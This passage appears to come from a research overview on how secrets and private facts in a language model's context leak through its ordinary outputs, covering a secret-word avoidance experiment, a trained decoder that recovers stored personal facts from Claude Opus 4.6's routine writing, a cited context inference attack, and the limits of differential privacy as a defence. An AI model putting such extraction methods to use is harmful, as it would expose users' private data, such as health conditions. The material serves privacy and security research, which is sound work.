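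When Holtzman and West told the models to avoid anything associated with the secret word, most steered so far from it that the reader usually picked the wrong story. With Claude Opus 4.6, the reader was right only 25% of the time, so someone who knew about this effect could reverse the reader's choices and be right 75% of the time. Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models told the same few jokes whatever the secret was.

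The experiment closest to membership inference used facts about a person that an assistant might store, such as a health condition. Fairoze and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a random selection of 15 facts and asked it to do routine tasks, such as writing an email. Their trained decoder identified which facts had been in the context with an advantage of 0.32, compared with 0.06 for a second model that looked for the facts in the text. At the second model's false-positive rate of 2.4%, the decoder found 14% of the facts and the second model found 8%. All the facts came from one made-up person, so this is only early evidence that the method would work on patients' records.

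*Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* reports a similar attack that uses harmless queries and a weaker model as a stand-in for the target. The attack succeeded up to 80% of the time on models that process images and text.

DP would limit these leaks too, because its guarantee covers every possible set of outputs, including lists that leave out one number. But the DP methods for prompts need many similar records, and a prompt with a single secret number doesn't have them. To protect the number, the model would have to write almost the same lists whatever the number was. Fairoze and colleagues think developers could train models to do this for short numbers, but don't know how to do it for secrets in ordinary language.
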